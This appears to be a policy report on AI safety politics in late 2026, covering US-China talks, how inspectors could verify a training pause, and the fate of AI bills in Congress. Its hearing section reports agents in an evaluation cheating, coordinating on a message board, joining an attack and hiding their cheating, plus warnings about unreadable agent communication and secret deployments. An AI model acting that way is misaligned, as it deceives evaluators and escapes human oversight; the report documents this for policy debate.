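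Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would cover military decisions, not how companies train or test new models, so it would not apply to an event like the Hugging Face incident, which began during an evaluation.

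Neither summit produced a pause, a limit on training or a right to inspect the other country's data centres. The talks do weaken the claim that China won't discuss AI safety at all, but they are far from the treaty Sanders wants.

### How inspectors could check a joint pause

Large training runs need many chips in one place, and the chips produce heat. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and worked out how much computing equipment the units could cool. Some buildings looked nearly identical to the others but had few cooling towers, so they probably contained no powerful AI chips. Water vapour and blurred fan blades showed that other buildings were running.

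Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of that of the largest American data centre, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips. Even at the low end, the site could break a pause like Sanders's. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 36,000 of them would reach his threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight days.

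Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, because both produce heat. Inspectors would need to go inside to tell them apart. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a company can answer customers with much smaller groups of chips. Inspectors could check how the chips are connected, examine records of their use, or insist that operators cut the fast links between groups.

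Small sites would be the hardest to police. Huawei plans to sell systems of 8,192 linked chips. A system of that size, built from this year's chips, each about half as powerful as an H100, would reach 10^25 operations in about 71 days. It would use only around half a percent of Huawei's 2026 production. Inspectors who tracked chips from the factory would have to account for more than 99% of them to be sure of noticing such a system, and smuggled chips would not appear in Huawei's records.

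A higher threshold would make checking much easier. The same small system would need about 19 years to reach a threshold of 10^27 operations, and the whole Inner Mongolia site would need about a year. But companies could then legally train far larger models than Sanders's bill allows. They could also keep finding better training methods in small experiments that no inspector would recognise as a breach.

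But checks would not have to catch every violation to be useful. If the United States entered a joint pause three months ahead, China would have to cheat at full speed for three months just to catch up. One hidden system could cross the legal threshold but could hardly keep up with the frontier. A programme large enough to keep up would need sites that satellites can find.

China would need the same assurance about the United States, which has about seven times as much AI computing power to inspect. Both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. That may be a bigger obstacle than the technical ones.

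### What would settle the question

If Chinese progress depends heavily on American chips and models, the restrictions of November 2026 should widen the American lead during 2027. Parekh estimated that the lead had already grown to nine months, from between three and six, but Raschka's measurement a few days later showed no such jump in the models people can use. If the lead is still about three months after a year of well-enforced restrictions, China can probably keep its pace without American help, and a pause by the United States alone would achieve very little. If the lead grows to a year, the United States could pause for six months and still be comfortably ahead.

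The United States can find out whether Beijing would join a pause only by proposing one. American negotiators could use the new dialogue to propose a pause with a start date, a computing limit and inspections, all binding on both countries. If Beijing refused, that would support Ernst's position.

The two governments could also test the inspections before relying on them. Each could open one data centre to the other's inspectors and secretly start a training run on some days but not others. If the inspectors couldn't identify those days, neither country would have good reason to trust a joint pause.

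## What Congress did after the briefing

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills that were pending when senators met Hinton on 16 September. Several senators had moved towards stricter rules, and an election had changed who would run both chambers. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Sanders's briefing. The Senate had held private meetings with AI experts before, on a much larger scale.

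### The 2023 forums and what came of them

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sent a Dear Colleague letter inviting senators to three private briefings on AI, one of them classified. That autumn he held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, and union and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, all of them raised their hands.

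In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, and left most of the rules to Senate committees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complained that the roadmap had little on guardrails and mentioned data centres only once.

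Congress passed very little AI legislation afterward. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed, despite support from both parties. The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had suggested a law of this kind, but the act does not deal with controlling powerful models. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who in 2026 were negotiating the Senate's bill on catastrophic risks.

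Sanders's briefing was unlikely to produce a law by itself. He had one hour and sat with the minority, whereas Schumer had a majority, several months and control over which bills reached the Senate floor. Sanders's advantage was that senators could choose between finished bills in September 2026, while most were still learning about the technology in 2023. A senator whom Hinton persuaded could have cosponsored a bill the same week.

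### Closed doors and a one-sided panel

Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked Schumer in 2023 to open his meetings to the public. They think the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure, because neither the press nor the public learned enough to see why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

There is little evidence that secrecy determined the outcome. Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one in May at which Altman testified to a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Those hearings didn't lead to a general AI law either.

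The argument about accountability is stronger. Schumer's office published written statements from many of the forum speakers, and the news site Tech Policy Press compiled an account of the meetings. Sanders's briefing left a much smaller public record. If the experts told senators they had a year left to act, voters can't find out which senators heard the warning and ignored it.

The argument for a closed briefing is that both senators and speakers can be more candid. Cotra, whose employer depends on AI companies for access, may have been franker about them than she would have been on camera. Hickok and Rotenberg answer that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even on national security. But the commission also interviewed many people in private, so its example supports doing both.

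The guest list is harder to defend. Hickok and Rotenberg objected that technology executives had "extraordinary access" to senators in 2023, and Sanders avoided that problem by inviting none. But Schumer's forums also brought together people who disagreed. Tegmark himself spoke at the second, and so did Marc Andreessen, an investor who strongly opposes regulating AI. The eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who share many of Hinton's fears, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers those fears far-fetched.

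Inviting Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the extinction argument, would have helped Sanders with Republicans, who could easily dismiss a panel of worried experts chosen by the sponsor of a ban. Sanders could reasonably say that senators already hear the optimistic view from lobbyists, and that a sceptic would have used up part of a short meeting, but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor lobbies for AI companies.

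### From the briefing to the election

On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. The day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

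The Cruz and Klobuchar bill had looked the most likely to pass, and on 10 September Gold reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. But by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told the reporters that the two sides did not yet agree on the text. Any markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

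Also on 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with AI executives, including Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Afterwards Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

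Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives signed. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists specific steps. It also accepts that turning those steps into law might make sense "over time", a small concession from Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier.

While the executives were in Washington, Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a new bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Another of Warner's bills would use the National Security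 Agency to review models.

Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of profit.

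Schatz told reporters that the Senate should come back if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. Otherwise, he thought it should deal with the subject in the lame duck session.

### The hearing on rogue AI

The Senate held one public hearing before the election, on 30 September, when Hawley's subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee met to discuss "Rogue AI". Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Nobody from OpenAI is on the witness list Liu reported, so senators heard about the Hugging Face incident mainly from the people who had investigated it.

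Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified publicly about what Cotra could have told senators in private two weeks earlier. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. By that count, about 12% of them used the message board and 7% joined the attack. Painter described the attack as "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious, days-long effort to hide their cheating.

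Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already found that one OpenAI model reasoned partly in something other than English, which they could not fully understand.

If future agents write notes that nobody can read, investigators like METR's could still count messages but might not be able to explain them. Hobbhahn said developers could train other models to translate, but called this "a very brittle solution".

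Hawley was most interested in who should pay for the damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told him that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law. Criminal law is harder to apply because it traditionally requires proof of intent. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

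David Sacks also favours liability, but as a substitute for regulation, while Hawley wants both. In a Washington Post article the day before the hearing, Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release and said he would introduce a separate bill on liability.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The example is a useful corrective to the rest of the hearing because a person started the attack and a basic precaution stopped it. But Gaudette also said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

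Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies never report many of the incidents. Congress can address this without settling whether AI could cause human extinction, and nearly every testing bill already includes a reporting rule.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska two weeks later brought them to 56 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

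Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and other results suggest that data centres accounted for much of the 56%. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community, and voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) attributes the Republicans' difficulties to Trump's unpopularity, fuel prices and the cost of living. The election result gives Democrats power to act on AI but isn't a mandate for any particular safety bill.

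AI then became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen is challenging Schumer, who held the 2023 forums, for majority leader. "The Senate moves like a glacier," Van Hollen said at a news conference (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan includes mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers, and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

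Van Hollen set out that plan in reply to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. In a letter of 19 November published by his Senate office (2026), Hickenlooper had told both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the next leader should have a plan for AI on the first day. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, a proposal close to the "skinny bill" that Greg Casar had floated eight days earlier.

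Hickenlooper wanted a select committee on AI too, as did Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. On 29 September, Keith (2026) reported Luján's call for one in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. A dedicated committee would give senators a permanent staff who understood the subject. But it could take months to set up, and existing committees may not want to give up their power over AI bills.

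Democratic committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas, which legally require a witness to appear, so Altman could not simply decline one. However, the committees will have to divide their time between AI companies' safety practices and other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many planned investigations. One of the most prominent concerns Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and it focuses on business conduct and chip exports.

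### Where the bills stood in early December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three detailed proposals for frontier AI that lawmakers had put forward by 4 December. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act; Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act; and three House members had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

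The revised FRONTIER Act drops the override, the most disputed part of the July version. That version's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new bill. The change may win votes from Democrats and from Republicans like Chip Roy, but Cruz and the White House particularly want the override.

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Cotra is right that agents could set up secret deployments by the end of February 2027, those measures would take effect more than a year too late.

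| Proposal | Main backers | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, government testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September; no known vote |
| S. 5493, ban and pause | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced 23 September; no known vote |
| Data centre moratorium | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Introduced in March; no known vote |
| AI wealth fund | Sanders (I) | Unveiled in June; no known vote |
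| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Revised version, without Obernolte (R) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in the House; no known vote |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Paul blocked it on 15 September |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Catastrophic-risk draft | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
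| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Introduced by 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |

Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January will expire. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but committees will have to start over.

Meanwhile, the administration has gone further than its September position. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force (presumably short for "super intelligence") had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. So companies may face an auditing requirement from the president before Congress votes on one.

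### How many votes a bill needs

A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup. If the committee approves it, the majority leader decides whether to bring it to the floor. Senators can then keep debating indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass the Senate. The House must also pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If he vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if everyone votes.

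Warner and Kennedy tried to skip most of this by asking for unanimous consent, so neither failure shows how many senators support the bills.

Before the election Republicans held 53 seats and the Democratic caucus 47. The table assumes that every senator on the sponsor's side votes yes.

| | With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats | From January, with 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic bill, to end debate | 13 Republicans | 4 Republicans |
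| Republican bill, to end debate | 7 Democrats | 16 Democrats |
| Democratic bill, to override a veto | 20 Republicans | 11 Republicans |

The outgoing Senate's party split may change slightly before January. The Ohio race was a special election, so the Democrat who won can take office once the state certifies the result. A Democratic bill would then need 12 Republican votes instead of 13.

Democrats would need only four Republicans to join them. Hawley supports mandatory testing, Kennedy proposed a kill switch, and Cruz and Thune have been negotiating a duty of care. But these four back three different approaches, and Cruz has already blocked one Democratic bill. Democrats would have to choose a text that all four could accept, or find other Republicans.

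Sanders's bill would be harder to pass. Even if all 56 members of the Democratic caucus voted for a ban and an open-ended pause, it would need four Republican votes. If ten members of the caucus refused, it would need 14.

For any bill Trump dislikes, the veto is a larger obstacle than the 60-vote rule. Democrats could get around that rule with a simple majority by changing how the Senate applies it, as both parties have already done for nominations, but they can't lower the number of votes needed to override a veto. A bill that gives the government power to block models will probably need either 11 Republican senators or Trump's signature. His administration's orders to AI companies are the best reason to think he might sign something.

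### Signs of the briefing's influence

No senator has publicly said that the briefing led them to change a vote, cosponsor legislation or take a new position. The most direct claim that it had an effect still comes from Tegmark, one of the invited speakers, who told Cirrone three days later that he believed concern was breaking through in Washington.

Much of what followed also had an earlier cause. Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, six days before the briefing, and Van Hollen wrote to the company the same day. Hawley's hearing is therefore weak evidence of the briefing's influence. Sanders introduced his bill a week after the briefing, but he had announced it two weeks before. When the bill came out, Cappelletti presented it as the work of two lawmakers. A group of new Senate cosponsors would have been much better evidence that the experts had persuaded senators.

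On 6 December, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for the first time for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). That brings her close to Sanders's position. She also wants to stop building data centres and selling powerful chips to China, and to create a joint committee modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.

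It is unclear whether the briefing influenced Slotkin's announcement. She made it almost twelve weeks after the briefing, following an election in which AI mattered to voters and days after Huang testified to Congress about Nvidia. She presented it as a matter of national security. It isn't known whether she attended the briefing, and she could have reached the same view without it.

In public, senators mostly cited the AI incidents themselves as their reasons. When Kim spoke for Warner's bill, he mentioned the safety failures that companies had disclosed in recent weeks. Senators would have read about those failures in the newspapers even if Sanders had never sent his letter.

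The briefing may still have had an effect. Hinton may have made a few senators take the subject more seriously, or given their staff a reason to study the bills. An effect that small would be easy to miss among everything else that happened that autumn. Senators also rarely explain where they first heard an argument, and one who had attended a private meeting might feel bound not to discuss it.
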